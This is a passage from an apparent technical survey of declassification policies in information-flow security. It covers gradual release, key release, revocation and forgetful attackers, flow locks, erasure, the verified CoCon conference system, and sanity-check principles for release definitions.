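Delimited release treats `h * h` as public even though the program never reaches the annotation, so it accepts the unmarked assignment. The step-by-step condition applies to the assignment that runs. If `h` is 2 in one state and 3 in another, this unmarked step sets `l` to 4 in the first and 9 in the second, so the program fails the condition.

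Restarting also makes it possible to combine programs safely. Take two threads:

`h := 0; l := h`

`h := h2`

Each thread satisfies noninterference on its own, since the first always sets `l` to 0 and the second never changes `l`. But if they run together, the second may run between the first's two assignments, and `l` receives the secret `h2`. The step-by-step condition rejects the first thread because `l := h` has to pass for every value of `h`, including values another thread might assign. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, prove for a modified version of the condition that secure programs remain secure when run in sequence or as parallel threads. A team can therefore check each part of a program separately.

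The price is that the condition rejects some harmless programs. The first thread above leaks nothing if no other thread can change `h`, but it fails anyway. Another example is

`[l := h]; l2 := h`

The second assignment publishes a value that is already public. The condition rejects the program because the restarted comparison does not account for what the program has already released. Gradual release, another policy about where releases happen, accepts the program because it accounts for what the attacker already knows.

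Non-disclosure can even reject a program because of code that never runs. In slightly simplified form, Sabelfeld and Sands's example is:

```
let u = false in
    if u then l := h
```

The variable `u` is local, so no other code can change it, and the program never copies `h`. But the restarted comparison includes states where `u` is true, as if an attacker could alter local variables.

In Mantel and Sands's condition, the matching of steps causes two further kinds of rejection. Because matching steps must be of the same kind, the condition rejects

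`if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l`

Both branches leave `l` unchanged, but the condition rejects the program because it assumes that an observer can see whether a step is a declassification. The condition accepts the program if the brackets are removed. Mantel and Reinhard's version does not assume that an observer can see which steps are declassifications.

The two runs must also proceed at the same speed. The program `if h = 0 then skip else (skip; skip)` fails this condition because one branch takes a step longer than the other. If nobody can observe the timing, no information leaks. But with several threads, the extra step may change which thread writes to a low variable first, and an attacker who controls the order in which threads run could exploit this. The stricter condition protects against this, but the programmer of a single-threaded program may have to pad the shorter branch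 for no benefit.

### What the declassifier may release

A policy that restricts where releases happen does not restrict what they release. Both `[l := h mod 2]` and `[l := h]` pass the step-by-step condition, although the first releases only whether the secret is odd and the second releases the whole secret. The earlier attack that overwrites two salaries before publishing the "average" also passes if its last assignment is marked, because the overwriting changes only high data and the release happens at the marked place. Mantel and Reinhard therefore add separate conditions, based on escape hatches, for what a program may release.

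The same gap exists in Rushby's encryption device. If the encryption unit copied messages without encrypting them, every message would still take the permitted route from Red to Black. The bypass is harder to secure, because it has to let headers through in plain text, and someone on the Red side could hide part of a message in a header. Rushby calls specifying what these components must do "a separate problem". According to Eggert and colleagues, the bypass has to check the structure and content of each header, and the encryption unit has to encrypt everything it outputs. The design assumes that both components are simple enough for someone to verify that they do this. The Red side can then be large and even contain malicious code, because the policy leaves it no other way to send information to the network.

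## What does gradual release require of an attacker's knowledge?

Step-by-step conditions restart the comparison after each release, so they don't account for what an observer has already learned. Gradual release, which Askarov and Sabelfeld proposed in 2007, tracks the observer's knowledge as the program runs. That knowledge may change when the program executes a `declassify` annotation but must stay the same at every other step.

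### Knowledge as a set of possible secrets

Suppose that a program has two secrets, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and publishes their sum:

`l := h1 + h2`

The attacker knows the program text and sees the value 10. Before the run, any of 100 pairs was possible. Afterwards, only nine remain:

(1, 9), (2, 8), (3, 7), (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4), (7, 3), (8, 2), (9, 1).

This set is called the attacker's knowledge, although a larger set means that the attacker knows less. The attacker has learned that the other 91 pairs are impossible. The same program reveals more in a run where the sum is 18, because the only possible pair is then (9, 9).

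In general, the attacker sees the low data at the start, every assignment to a low variable as it happens, and the end of the run. Call each of these visible steps a low event, and let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the low events so far. If the program *C* started in state *s*₀, the attacker's knowledge is

*K*(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) is the set of states *s* such that *s* ≈ *s*₀ and *C*, started in *s*, produces ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ as its first *n* low events.

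This set can only shrink as the run goes on. A state is in the set after *n* events only if the program produces all *n* of them from that state, so the state was also in the set after the first *n* − 1. If the program above then publishes `h1`, and its value is 3, the set shrinks from nine pairs to (3, 7), and no later output can make (4, 6) possible again.

The full definition considers only starting states from which the program finishes, so gradual release, like basic noninterference, ignores what an attacker learns from whether a program finishes. In `while h ≠ 0 do skip; l := 1`, anyone who sees the assignment to `l` can infer that `h` is 0, but the definition treats this as known from the start because the program finishes only when `h` is 0. The definition also places no condition on a program that never finishes. For example, `l := h; while true do skip` satisfies it, although it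 publishes the secret in its first step. Askarov and Myers found the same gap in the early definitions of robustness.

### When the set may shrink

A release event is a low event that comes from a `declassify` annotation. The definition is:

*C* satisfies gradual release if, in every run that finishes, each low event ℓᵢ that is not a release event leaves the attacker's knowledge unchanged: *K*(ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ) = *K*(ℓ₁, …, ℓᵢ₋₁).

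For the first event, the set on the right contains every state that is low-equivalent to *s*₀ and from which *C* finishes.

A program with no annotations has no release events, so the set of starting states the attacker considers possible must stay the same for the whole run. Every low-equivalent starting state is then still possible at the end, so they all produce the same low events, which is the definition of noninterference. The converse also holds, because if all low-equivalent states produce the same low events, no event can rule any of them out.

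This version of noninterference is stricter than one that compares only final values, because the attacker also sees intermediate values. The program `l := h; l := 0` always ends with `l` = 0, but the attacker reads the secret from `l` before the program overwrites it.

### Releases in branches and repeated releases

The end of a run counts as a low event because an attacker can learn from a release that does not happen. Consider this program, where `h` is 0 or 1 and 1 means true:

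`if h then l := declassify(h1)`

If `h` is 1, the program publishes `h1`, and the attacker also learns that `h` is 1. Gradual release allows this, since the attacker learns both facts at a release event. If `h` is 0, the program ends without assigning anything to `l`. The attacker sees only the end of the run and infers that `h` is 0. The end of a run is not a release event, so the program violates gradual release.

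The programmer can repair it by releasing the test first:

`l := declassify(h ≠ 0); if l then l1 := declassify(h1)`

The attacker now learns at the first release event whether `h` is 0. If it is, the set already contains only states with `h` = 0 when the run ends, so the attacker learns nothing more from the ending. Gradual release therefore accepts the program.

The definition is more permissive when both branches contain a release:

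`if h then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)`

Suppose the program publishes 3. The attacker can infer that either `h` is 1 and `h1` is 3, or `h` is 0 and `h2` is 3. The attacker learns all of this from a release event, and every run ends immediately afterwards, so the program satisfies gradual release. Mantel and Sands's condition rejects a program of this form unless the programmer marks the release of the test separately. Gradual release does reject the longer program that Askarov and Sabelfeld discuss, which continues with `l2 := h`, because the attacker learns from that unmarked assignment which possibility is true.

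Publishing a secret again after its release causes no difficulty:

`l := declassify(h); l := h`

If `h` is 7, the release event shrinks the set to the states in which `h` is 7, and the unmarked assignment does not change the set. Conditions that restart the comparison after each step reject this program.

Gradual release is stricter than delimited release about a program that declassifies a variable after emptying it:

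```
h1 := h2;
h2 := 0;
l1 := declassify(h2);
h2 := h1;
l2 := h2
```

If `h2` starts at 7, the run goes as follows:

| Step | `h2` after the step | What the attacker sees | What the attacker knows about the starting value of `h2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h1 := h2` | 7 | Nothing | Nothing |
| `h2 := 0` | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| `l1 := declassify(h2)` | 0 | `l1` = 0 | Nothing |
| `h2 := h1` | 7 | Nothing | Nothing |
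| `l2 := h2` | 7 | `l2` = 7 | It is 7 |

Delimited release accepts this program because its escape hatch is the starting value of `h2`. Gradual release rejects it because the set shrinks at the last assignment, which has no annotation. A reviewer who examined only the annotated statement would find that it releases a harmless zero.

### What the type rule checks

To enforce gradual release, a compiler can apply the usual rules for explicit and implicit flows and add one rule for releases. It accepts `x := declassify(e)` if

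*pc* ⊑ label(`x`).

Here the program-counter label *pc* is high if a secret may have influenced whether execution reaches this point. The rule therefore forbids a release to a low variable inside any branch or loop that depends on a secret. It rejects `if h then l := declassify(h1)` and accepts the version that releases `h` before the branch. Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that every program that passes the check satisfies gradual release.

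The expression *e* does not appear in the condition. At a release event the attacker's set may shrink by any amount, so no value of *e* can violate the definition. The only danger is that the attacker learns something from whether the release happens, which *pc* covers. The compiler therefore treats `declassify(h mod 2)` and `declassify(h)` alike, and accepts the program that overwrites two salaries before publishing their "average".

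In other respects the check is stricter than the definition. It rejects `l := declassify(h); l := h` because `h` is still a high variable at the second assignment. The programmer can avoid this by copying the released value from `l` instead. The check also rejects the program that releases `h1` in one branch and `h2` in the other.

Preventing laundering requires some limit on how far the set may shrink at each release. Askarov and Sabelfeld suggest attaching an escape hatch to each release event and checking that the attacker learns only what that hatch's value reveals. After a program releases an average salary, for instance, every starting state with the same average should still be possible. The salary attack would fail this test because it publishes one person's salary, which rules out most of those states. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) makes a similar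 comparison. It gives each release point a flag for a particular expression and reports a leak if the attacker knows more than the program has declassified so far.

*Localized Delimited Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) combines limits on what a program releases with limits on where it does so. According to Askarov (2007), in *Policies and mechanisms for secure information release*, an existing type system designed to control only what a program releases enforces both.

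### Releasing a key

Programs declassify information in two ways. Some reveal a secret value, as when a seller delivers a file or a player shows a card. Others publish a ciphertext and rely on encryption to protect its contents. Askarov and Sabelfeld wanted one definition for both, because permission to release encrypted data should not allow the release of the plaintext.

They extend the language with commands that create keys, encrypt, decrypt and release keys. It no longer has a `declassify` annotation, and a release event now occurs only when the program releases a key. In the extended language,

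`l := declassify(e)`

becomes

```
k := newkey();
t := encrypt(k, e);
release(k);
l := decrypt(k, t)
```

Declassifying a value is the same as encrypting it under a fresh key and immediately publishing the key. A program satisfies the original definition of gradual release exactly when its translation, which replaces each declassification with these two steps, satisfies the extended definition.

This works because publishing a ciphertext does not change the attacker's knowledge as long as the key is secret. The model assumes that an attacker without the key cannot rule out any text that the ciphertext might contain. Three short programs show the effect:

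| Program | Does it satisfy gradual release? |
|---|---|
| `k := newkey(); l := encrypt(k, h)` | Yes |
| `k := newkey(); l := encrypt(k, h); l2 := h` | No |
| `k := newkey(); l := encrypt(k, h); release(k); l2 := h` | Yes |

In the program that fails, the attacker knows nothing about `h` until the unmarked assignment reveals it. When the program releases the key first, the attacker can decrypt `l`, so the set of possible values for `h` shrinks at the release event and the last assignment reveals nothing new. Delimited release handles encryption less well, because a policy that permits releasing a ciphertext may also permit releasing the plaintext.

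The model cannot simply treat all ciphertexts as alike, though. Consider:

`x := encrypt(k1, h1); if h then y := encrypt(k2, h2) else y := x`

An attacker who can read neither ciphertext can still learn whether `h` is true by checking whether `x` and `y` are the same. In the model, each encryption therefore mixes in an extra value, called an initial vector, and two ciphertexts count as alike only if their initial vectors match. A fresh ciphertext then looks different from a copy of `x`, so gradual release rejects the program.

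Releasing one key may also reveal another. If a program publishes `encrypt(k1, k2)` and later releases `k1`, the attacker can decrypt the message to obtain `k2`, and can then read anything the program later encrypts under `k2`. The definition therefore treats a key as released if an attacker could extract it from the published data, and the type system tracks which keys depend on which.

A film distributor might use these commands to send out a large file before its release date. The distributor publishes the encrypted film early, and on the day itself only has to publish a short key:

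```
k := newkey();
out_film := encrypt(k, film);
...
release(k);
out_key := k
```

The type system accepts this program. If a programmer moves `release(k)` above the encryption, the attacker already has the key when the ciphertext appears. The film then becomes public at an ordinary assignment, and the type system rejects the program. In general, a program may publish secrets encrypted under a key only before it releases that key.

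The guarantee covers the order of events but not the date, although Askarov and Sabelfeld describe this as preventing premature release of the key. A program that released the key one step after publishing the encrypted film would also pass, since the translation of `declassify` works that way. The programmer still has to make the program wait until the right day.

The interest in keys came from mental poker, where encryption replaces shuffling. After the game, the players reveal their keys so that the others can check that nobody cheated. The type system ensures that a player's program never uses a key to protect cards after revealing it. Askarov reports that the declassifications in a case study of such a protocol ranged from relabelling ciphertexts, which is nearly harmless, to releasing secret keys, which is dangerous.

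All of this depends on an idealised form of encryption. Askarov and Sabelfeld did not prove that the standard security guarantees of real encryption schemes are enough to protect the programs their definition accepts, and left that proof for later work.

### Attackers who forget

Gradual release assumes that the attacker remembers every observation. That seems a cautious assumption, and it is, as long as permissions are never withdrawn. But an employee may change jobs or a subscription may run out. Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, give the example of Alice, who subscribes to a streaming service. In the programs below, `allow` and `forbid` change the policy on what Alice may learn, and `show` produces an output that she sees:

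| Film shown again | Message shown |
|---|---|
| `allow film` | `allow film` |
| `show film` | `show film` |
| `forbid film` | `forbid film` |
| `show film` | `show "No subscription"` |

The program that shows the film after the subscription has ended should fail, and the one that shows the message should pass. Both fail a natural test, which requires that Alice never know more than the current policy allows, because the set of possible films shrinks to one when she watches the film and can't grow again when her subscription ends. Van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015) point out in *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* that such a test makes every revocation also apply to the past, so nobody could ever use a permission that someone might later withdraw.

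Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, restrict what an attacker learns from each new output instead. Let *P* be the set of starting states that the current policy treats as indistinguishable from the actual one. The condition is:

*K*(after the output) ⊇ *K*(before the output) ∩ *P*.

The output may rule out a state only if the policy allows the attacker to distinguish that state from the actual one. The message now passes, because it rules out no films. But showing the film again passes too, at least if Alice has a perfect memory. She already knows what the film is, so she learns nothing new from the second showing.

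Now suppose that Alice forgets the first showing. Before the second showing, she has no idea which film it will be, and afterwards she knows. The current policy forbids her from learning this, so the program fails. The message still passes, since it is the same for every film. Askarov and Chong conclude that a program may be secure against an attacker with perfect recall but insecure against a weaker, more realistic one.

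We can describe an attacker by a rule for updating its memory after each output. The attacker's knowledge is then the set of starting states that could have led to its present memory. If two sequences of outputs leave the attacker with the same memory, it cannot tell them apart.

Requiring security against every possible attacker would make some harmless programs look insecure, because of the way some attackers forget. Suppose a program publishes `x`, which is 0 or 1, while the policy allows this, and then publishes the number 2 after the policy forbids releasing `x`. Consider an attacker who remembers seeing a 1 but ignores a 0. If `x` is 0, the attacker's memory after the first output is the same as before the program started, so both values still seem possible. When the 2 arrives, the attacker reasons that a 1 would have left a trace, so `x` must be 0. The attacker therefore learns `x`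 while the policy forbids it, even though the output that reveals it is always 2.

Van Delft and colleagues avoid this by crediting every attacker with knowing how many outputs there have been. In the example, the attacker then knows after the first output that it was not a 1, so the 2 adds nothing. Their condition also disregards anything that an attacker could infer just from the number of outputs, as most practical tools do. With these changes, they prove that a program is secure against all attackers exactly when it passes a test on pairs of runs:

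If the policy treats two starting states as alike when the run from the first state produces its *n*th output, then any *n*th output from the second state's run must be the same.

One program fails because two different films give different outputs at the second showing. The other passes because its message is the same in both runs. The proof also shows that security is hardest to achieve against an attacker who remembers only the number of outputs so far.

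The test catches a less obvious leak, in which the secret determines whether the policy changes:

```
allow x;  show x;
if x > 0 then (show 1; forbid x);
show 2;
show 3
```

If `x` is 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 2, 3. If `x` is 0, they are 0, 2, 3. The third output is 2 in one case and 3 in the other, so it reveals whether `x` is positive. When `x` is 1, that output comes after the policy has forbidden any further release of `x`, so the program violates gradual release.

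Van Delft and colleagues enforce the condition with a type system that works out which variables each output may depend on. A separate step compares these variables with the policy in force at that point, so an owner who changes the policy can reuse the analysis of the program.

Ahmadian and Balliu think that assuming a forgetful attacker is often the wrong remedy, because the policy change itself may be at fault. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob both allow Eve to learn their salaries, and a program shows her the average. Alice then withdraws her permission but Bob does not, and the program shows Eve his salary. If the average is 40,000 and Bob earns 50,000, Eve can work out that Alice earns 30,000.

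Askarov and Chong's condition accepts this program even if Eve remembers everything, because the second output reveals only Bob's salary and Eve infers the rest from what she already knew. The test on pairs of runs also accepts it, because the second output does not depend on Alice's salary. Yet Eve learns Alice's exact salary after Alice has withdrawn her permission.

According to Ahmadian and Balliu, one cannot consistently assume that Eve has a perfect memory and also forbid her to know something that she has already partly learned. They return to the simple requirement that an attacker never know more than the current policy allows, and they treat a policy change as inconsistent if the attacker already knows too much when it happens. The designer chooses which attacker to assume. One option is an attacker who forgets everything whenever the policy changes:

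| Program | Perfect memory | Forgets at each policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Film shown again | Rejected | Rejected |
| Message shown | Rejected, because the policy change is inconsistent | Accepted |
| Average, then Bob's salary | Rejected, because the policy change is inconsistent | Accepted |

Ahmadian and Balliu prove that an attacker with a perfect memory is again stronger than one who forgets, once inconsistent policy changes are ruled out. Askarov and Chong's result therefore depends on allowing a policy to withdraw information that the attacker still remembers.

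The choice of attacker model depends on what the revocation is supposed to achieve. A streaming service wants to stop showing the film and doesn't mind if Alice remembers it, so the attacker who forgets is a reasonable model. For the salaries the same model would be unsafe, because Eve could defeat the revocation by writing down one number.

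## How can a policy state when a release is allowed?

Gradual release relies on the programmer to time each release correctly, as with the film distributor's key. A policy can instead name the events that must come before a release, such as a payment or the close of an auction. Sabelfeld and Sands class these policies under "when", along with limits on how long it takes to compute a secret.

### Conditions in the label

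In *Security Policies for Downgrading* (2004), Chong and Myers attach the conditions to the data. A label has the form

ℓ₀ –*c*₁→ ℓ₁ –*c*₂→ … –*c*ₖ→ ℓₖ.

The data starts at level ℓ₀. A program may declassify it to ℓ₁ at a point where the condition *c*₁ holds, from there to ℓ₂ where *c*₂ holds, and so on. A vendor might give a software key the label

`high –(paid ≥ price)→ low`

and a sealed bid might carry

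`bidder –(bidding closed)→ auctioneer –(winner announced)→ public`.

With this label, the auctioneer can't open a bid while others are still bidding, and the public can see it only after the result.

The matching guarantee is noninterference "until". For a label with one condition, take two runs that start with different secrets and agree on everything else. As long as neither run has reached the declassification, an observer must see the same outputs in both. Here is a program that sells a key:

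```
preview := key mod 10;
wait for payment;
out := declassify(key)
```

If the key is 4821 in the first run and 4822 in the second, `preview` is 1 in the first and 2 in the second before anyone has paid, so the program fails. Without its first line, the program passes, because the runs look the same until the payment arrives and may differ afterwards.

The escape hatch for the sale of information tested `paid` only in the initial state. A condition in a label must hold when the program reaches the release, so the payment can arrive during the run. Conditions can also refer to other releases. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a program declassify either of two secrets but not both. One secret might be an encrypted message and the other the one-time pad that decrypts it, a string of random digits as long as the message. Together they reveal the whole message, though neither reveals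 anything about it alone. The rule depends only on whether a declassification has happened, so declassifying the pad would block the release of the encrypted message even if that declassification revealed nothing about the pad.

The guarantee covers little of what happens after the release. Sabelfeld and Sands take a program that checks a password and declassifies the result, then add code at the end that publishes an unrelated secret. The comparison of runs stops at the last declassification, so it misses the added code. Chong and Myers avoid the problem by applying their definition only to programs that have already passed a type check, which rejects the added code. They also assume that these programs declassify data only when the conditions hold, which a separate analysis must confirm.

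### Opening and closing locks

A condition in a label says when data may move down, but many permissions also end. Broberg and Sands designed flow locks for this purpose. A lock is a flag that the program can open and close, and the policy on each piece of data lists who may receive it and which locks must be open at the time. The vendor's key might have the policy

`{vendor; Paid ⇒ customer}`,

which lets the vendor read the key at any time and the customer only while `Paid` is open. The sale becomes:

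```
wait for payment;
open Paid;
out := key;
close Paid
```

The compiler tracks which locks are open at each point. It accepts the assignment to `out` here but would reject it before `open Paid` or after `close Paid`. A policy can require several locks to be open at once. For example, a bid with the policy `{bidder; Closed, Checked ⇒ everyone}` becomes public only when the bidding has closed and someone has checked the bids.

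Paralocks, a later version by Broberg and Sands, gives locks parameters. The policy `Paid(c, f) ⇒ c` on a film *f* lets any customer *c* receive the film while the lock `Paid(c, f)` is open. Locks can also represent jobs, so a hospital could write `Doctor(x) ⇒ x` on its records and close the lock `Doctor(x)` when *x* leaves.

An open lock does not guarantee that the event it stands for has happened. If a programmer opens `Paid` without waiting for the payment, the rest of the program still passes the check. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, therefore separate three levels of control: which flows a policy can ever permit, how those permissions change during a run, and which changes are allowed. A rule at the last level might forbid top-secret data from ever flowing to the secret level, whatever locks a program opens, or require that permissions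 only grow.

Policies about which routes information may take between parties can change in the same way. In *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), whether one party may send information to another depends on the sequence of actions so far. For instance, a declassifier could be allowed to pass on a report only after an approval.

### Using data after permission ends

Once permissions can end, a policy has to say what becomes of data that has already moved. The streaming service and the salaries in the previous section showed that the answer depends on what the observer remembers. Broberg and colleagues find several such choices, and for each they give one setting where a flow seems harmless and another where the same flow seems wrong:

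| Question | A setting where the answer is yes | A setting where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| May a program release the data again after permission ends? | A security agency has released a file to the military | A program wrote a card number to a log and has since cleared the log |
| May it do so if the recipient still has a copy? | The card number is still in the log | A customer wants to download a magazine again after a subscription has ended |
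| May data reach someone in two permitted steps if a direct flow was never permitted? | User input passes through two filters on its way to a database | A patient's record reaches a doctor who joined the hospital after the patient left |
| Does permission alone count as a release, even if the program sends nothing? | The recipient is an application that reads memory directly | The recipient is a person looking at a screen |

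In the hospital example, the program runs as follows:

```
allow patient to hospital
hospital_copy := record
forbid patient to hospital
allow hospital to new_doctor
new_doctor_copy := hospital_copy
```

Each assignment obeys the policy in force at the time, but whether the program is secure depends on how one measures what the new doctor learns. The program fails a definition based on what the doctor learns about the data at the start of the run, because the doctor learns the patient's record and no permission ever covered that. It passes a definition based on what the doctor learns about the data in memory just before the last step, because by then the record is also the hospital's data.

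Definitions don't always match what their designers intended. Rx, a system by Swamy and colleagues, was meant to forbid flows of this kind. A programmer can prevent them by putting the code in a transaction, which undoes its changes to memory if the policy changes in a way that matters. But Broberg and colleagues find that Rx's formal security condition restarts the comparison of runs whenever a policy change permits more, so it accepts the flow. They also find that, in Broberg and Sands's own systems, the definition for flow locks forbids a program to release data again once permission has ended, while the one for Paralocks permits it. They leave noninterference "until" out of their comparison because it does not specify how a program may treat data after releasing it.

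Closing a lock prevents new releases but leaves existing copies where they are. An erasure policy requires the system to remove them as well. It is the opposite of declassification, because the data becomes more restricted when the condition holds. A shop might be free to use a customer's card number until the payment clears, after which nothing in its records may depend on the number. To test this, compare two runs with different card numbers. Once the payment has cleared, the shop's records must be the same in both. Consider:

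```
log := card;
charge(card);
receipt := card mod 10000;
log := 0
```

The program clears the log but still violates the erasure policy, because `receipt` holds the last four digits. If the customer agrees that the shop may keep those digits, the policy has to permit that release and require the shop to erase everything else. Chong and Myers later combined declassification and erasure policies. Erasure constrains only the system, so a clerk who has read the number may still remember it, and the recipient of an expiring message may still remember what it said.

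### When the condition is a secret

All the conditions so far have been public events. A condition that depends on a secret can reveal that secret, because anyone who knows the policy can draw conclusions from whether the release occurs. Suppose that a bank lets a lender have a customer's name if the customer's balance meets a threshold:

`if balance ≥ threshold then out := declassify(name)`

The policy permits the release of the name and has no rule about the balance. But the lender also learns from each request whether the balance is at least the threshold. If the lender may choose the threshold and make repeated requests, they can find the exact balance in the same way as the loop in the electronic wallet. Once the lender has the name, the only use of further requests is to test the balance.

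The type rule for gradual release would make the programmer declassify the comparison first, which at least makes the release of information about the balance explicit. The bank could then refuse the release or limit the number of requests. Sending encrypted dummy messages when the balance is too low would hide the outcome from someone watching the network, but not from the lender who decrypts them. The simplest remedy is to choose a condition that everyone is allowed to know, such as a date or a payment.

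### A conference manager with proven limits

In a conference management system, who can read each document depends on the stage of the process. Researchers submit papers, programme committee members review and discuss them, and the authors eventually receive the reviews and a decision. *CoCon* (Popescu, Lammich and Hou, 2021) describes a working system of this kind and a proof that its core releases no more than it should.

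Rules about who may open which document would not prevent every leak. In an example from Popescu and colleagues, committee members see a list of all papers and their scores, except the scores of papers they wrote. If the system sorts the list by average score, a member can estimate their own paper's score from its position without opening a review.

The proof uses a definition called bounded-deducibility security, which has four parts:

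- *O* gives what a chosen group of users observes in a run, namely their own actions and the system's replies.
- *S* gives the sequence of secrets in the run, such as the successive versions of a paper.
- The bound *B* says which other sequences of secrets must remain possible in the group's eyes.
- The trigger *T* is an event that lifts the bound.

The definition is:

The system is secure if, for every possible run *r* in which *T* never occurs and every sequence *s*′ that *B* relates to *S*(*r*), some possible run *r*′ has *O*(*r*′) = *O*(*r*) and *S*(*r*′) = *s*′.

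The group learns nothing about the secrets beyond what *B* allows, unless *T* occurs. Because the definition covers groups, the guarantee holds even if several users pool what they know.

One of the proven properties says that a group of users learns nothing about a paper beyond its last submitted version, unless one of them becomes an author of it. The secrets are the uploaded versions, and the trigger is that someone in the group becomes an author. The bound relates two sequences of uploads if neither is empty and both end with the same version. Suppose that an author uploads a draft, then a revision, then the final text:

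| Another sequence of uploads | Must the group be unable to rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A different draft, then the same final text | Yes |
| The final text only | Yes |
| The same draft and revision, then a different final text | No |

Committee members are allowed to read the final text, so they are also allowed to rule out the last row. The property is strict about the other rows. If the system displayed "version 3" beside the paper, a committee member could rule out that the paper was uploaded only once, and the system would violate the property even though nobody had seen any of the draft.

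This property does not limit when the committee may read the final text. Under a separate property with an earlier trigger, a group of users learns nothing about the paper unless one of them becomes an author, or is on the committee once the conference has reached the bidding phase, when members choose papers to review. The exception is that the users may learn that nobody has uploaded anything. Popescu and colleagues had to allow this in the bound because no paper can exist before submissions open, so users can infer it from the public schedule.

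Because the guarantee for one trigger ends when the trigger occurs, the system needs several properties for each kind of document. Together, those for a review set these limits:

| Reader | The most they may learn about a review |
|---|---|
| Anyone with none of the roles below | That nobody has edited it |
| Authors of the paper, from the notification phase | The last version before notification |
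| Committee members without a conflict of interest, from the discussion phase | The last version before the discussion, and all later versions |
| The reviewer | Everything |

Users could get around these limits if they could give themselves the roles, so Popescu and colleagues also prove that every role was properly obtained. For instance, anyone listed as an author either registered the paper or was added by another author, in a chain that leads back to the person who registered it.

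Triggers work well for a conference because it moves through its phases in order. On a social network, users may become friends, fall out and become friends again, so access can open and close many times. For CoSMed, a verified social network, the researchers had to put these periods of access into the bound and did not use the trigger. Popescu, Bauereiss and Lammich (2021) describe a version of the framework for systems in which the same action can have several possible results.

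### The proof and what it left out

Popescu and colleagues wrote the core of CoCon in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The core accepts 45 kinds of action, and the proof covers ten confidentiality properties. The proof took three person-months, including building tools that later proofs could reuse. It needed about 20 supporting facts, for example that nobody reviews a paper they have a conflict with.

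For each property, the proof constructs the alternative run step by step alongside the real one. For the property about the last submitted version, both runs take the same steps until someone registers the paper. During the submission phase, they may differ only in the paper's content. The alternative run makes all but its last upload, then makes that one at the same time as the real run makes its last. Both now contain the same final text, so they are identical again before any committee member can read the paper.

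The definition requires only that the alternative run be possible, however unlikely. A committee member who knows from outside the system that an author always uploads a single version can rule out the other sequences. The proof does not cover such outside knowledge, leaks through timing, or someone who logs in as another user. Popescu and colleagues also had to trust the tool that translated the core into an ordinary programming language, and the web application around the core, which handled logins.

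Two conferences used CoCon, with about 70 users in 2015 and 110 in 2016. In 2016, a programming error in the web application occasionally mixed up two users' login tokens under heavy traffic, giving one user the other's access. The verified core worked as proven, but it received requests under the wrong name. Andrew Tolmach, a committee member, noticed the problem, and the developers needed three and a half days to find and fix the error, partly because they doubted that such a leak could exist in a verified system. Tolmach called the episode a clear illustration of "the perils of overselling (even to oneself) the benefits of verification". The damage was probably small, because sensitive pages were at least two clicks from the main menu and the error would have had to occur twice in a row for a user to reach one. Existing tools for finding this type of error could have detected it.

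## What tests should a release policy pass, and can the four dimensions be combined?

A shop that logs at most four digits of a card number per purchase can still reveal all sixteen in four purchases if an attacker picks the digits. Sabelfeld and Sands use this example to show the danger of covering only one dimension, since the policy limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits. They compare release policies to network defence, which has to cover the whole perimeter because attackers look for the weakest point.

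The definitions themselves can also be faulty. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore propose four principles as "sanity checks". When they applied these principles to their own earlier work, they found anomalies that had gone unnoticed.

### Four principles and the programs that break them

Semantic consistency requires that replacing code with equivalent code never changes whether a program is secure, provided that neither piece contains a declassification. Without it, refactoring code that declassifies nothing could make a secure program insecure. Dam and Giambiagi's admissibility, which permits releases only through the functions named in a protocol, violates this principle. If the policy names a function `f` that returns its input unchanged, then `l := f(h)` is admissible but `l := h` is not, although both programs do the same thing.

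Conservativity requires a definition to agree with noninterference on programs that contain no declassification. Noninterference "until" fails on this program:

`if h > h then l := 0`

No number is greater than itself, so the program does nothing and satisfies noninterference. But the definition relies on a type check, which rejects the program because it assigns to a low variable in a branch that depends on `h`. The definition also fails semantic consistency, because it would accept `skip`, which behaves the same way. Every definition that relies on a type check has this problem. A type checker always finishes with an answer, but no algorithm can tell in general whether two programs behave alike, so some pair of equivalent programs must get different answers.

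Monotonicity of release requires that adding a declassification to a secure program never makes it insecure, since each declassification permits more information to be released. Mantel and Sands's step-by-step condition violates this principle because it accepts `if h = 42 then l := l else l := l` but rejects the same program once the programmer marks one of the two assignments as a declassification.

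Non-occlusion requires that a declassification never hide another leak. Delimited release fails this test on the earlier program, `if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)`, because the `declassify` in the unreachable branch hides the unmarked leak in the branch that runs. Qualified robustness can fail in a similar way, because it lets an endorsed value be anything, so code that never runs can count as reachable and hide a real leak.

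A special case of non-occlusion gives a simple test for trailing attacks. When a secure program that finishes is followed by an insecure program that uses only new variables, a security definition should reject the combined program. Noninterference "until" fails this test without the type check, as the earlier password checker with added code shows.

Sabelfeld and Sands apply the four principles to the main definitions, mostly without formal proofs:

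| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence relations | Passes | Passes | Does not apply | Passes |
| Delimited release | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Relaxed noninterference | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Robust declassification | Passes* | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Qualified robustness | Passes* | Passes | Passes | Fails |
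| Mantel and Sands's condition | Passes* | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Admissibility | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Noninterference "until" | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The same, without the type check | Passes* | Passes | Fails | Fails |

An asterisk means that the definition passes only if "equivalent" has an unusually strict meaning. For example, robust declassification assumes the attacker can see every assignment to a low variable, even one that changes nothing. It accepts `if h then skip else skip` and rejects `if h then l := l else skip`. Most programmers would call these programs equivalent, but an attacker who could see the assignment `l := l` would learn `h`. Assuming such an attacker is safe, but it means rejecting some harmless programs.

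### What the principles cannot establish

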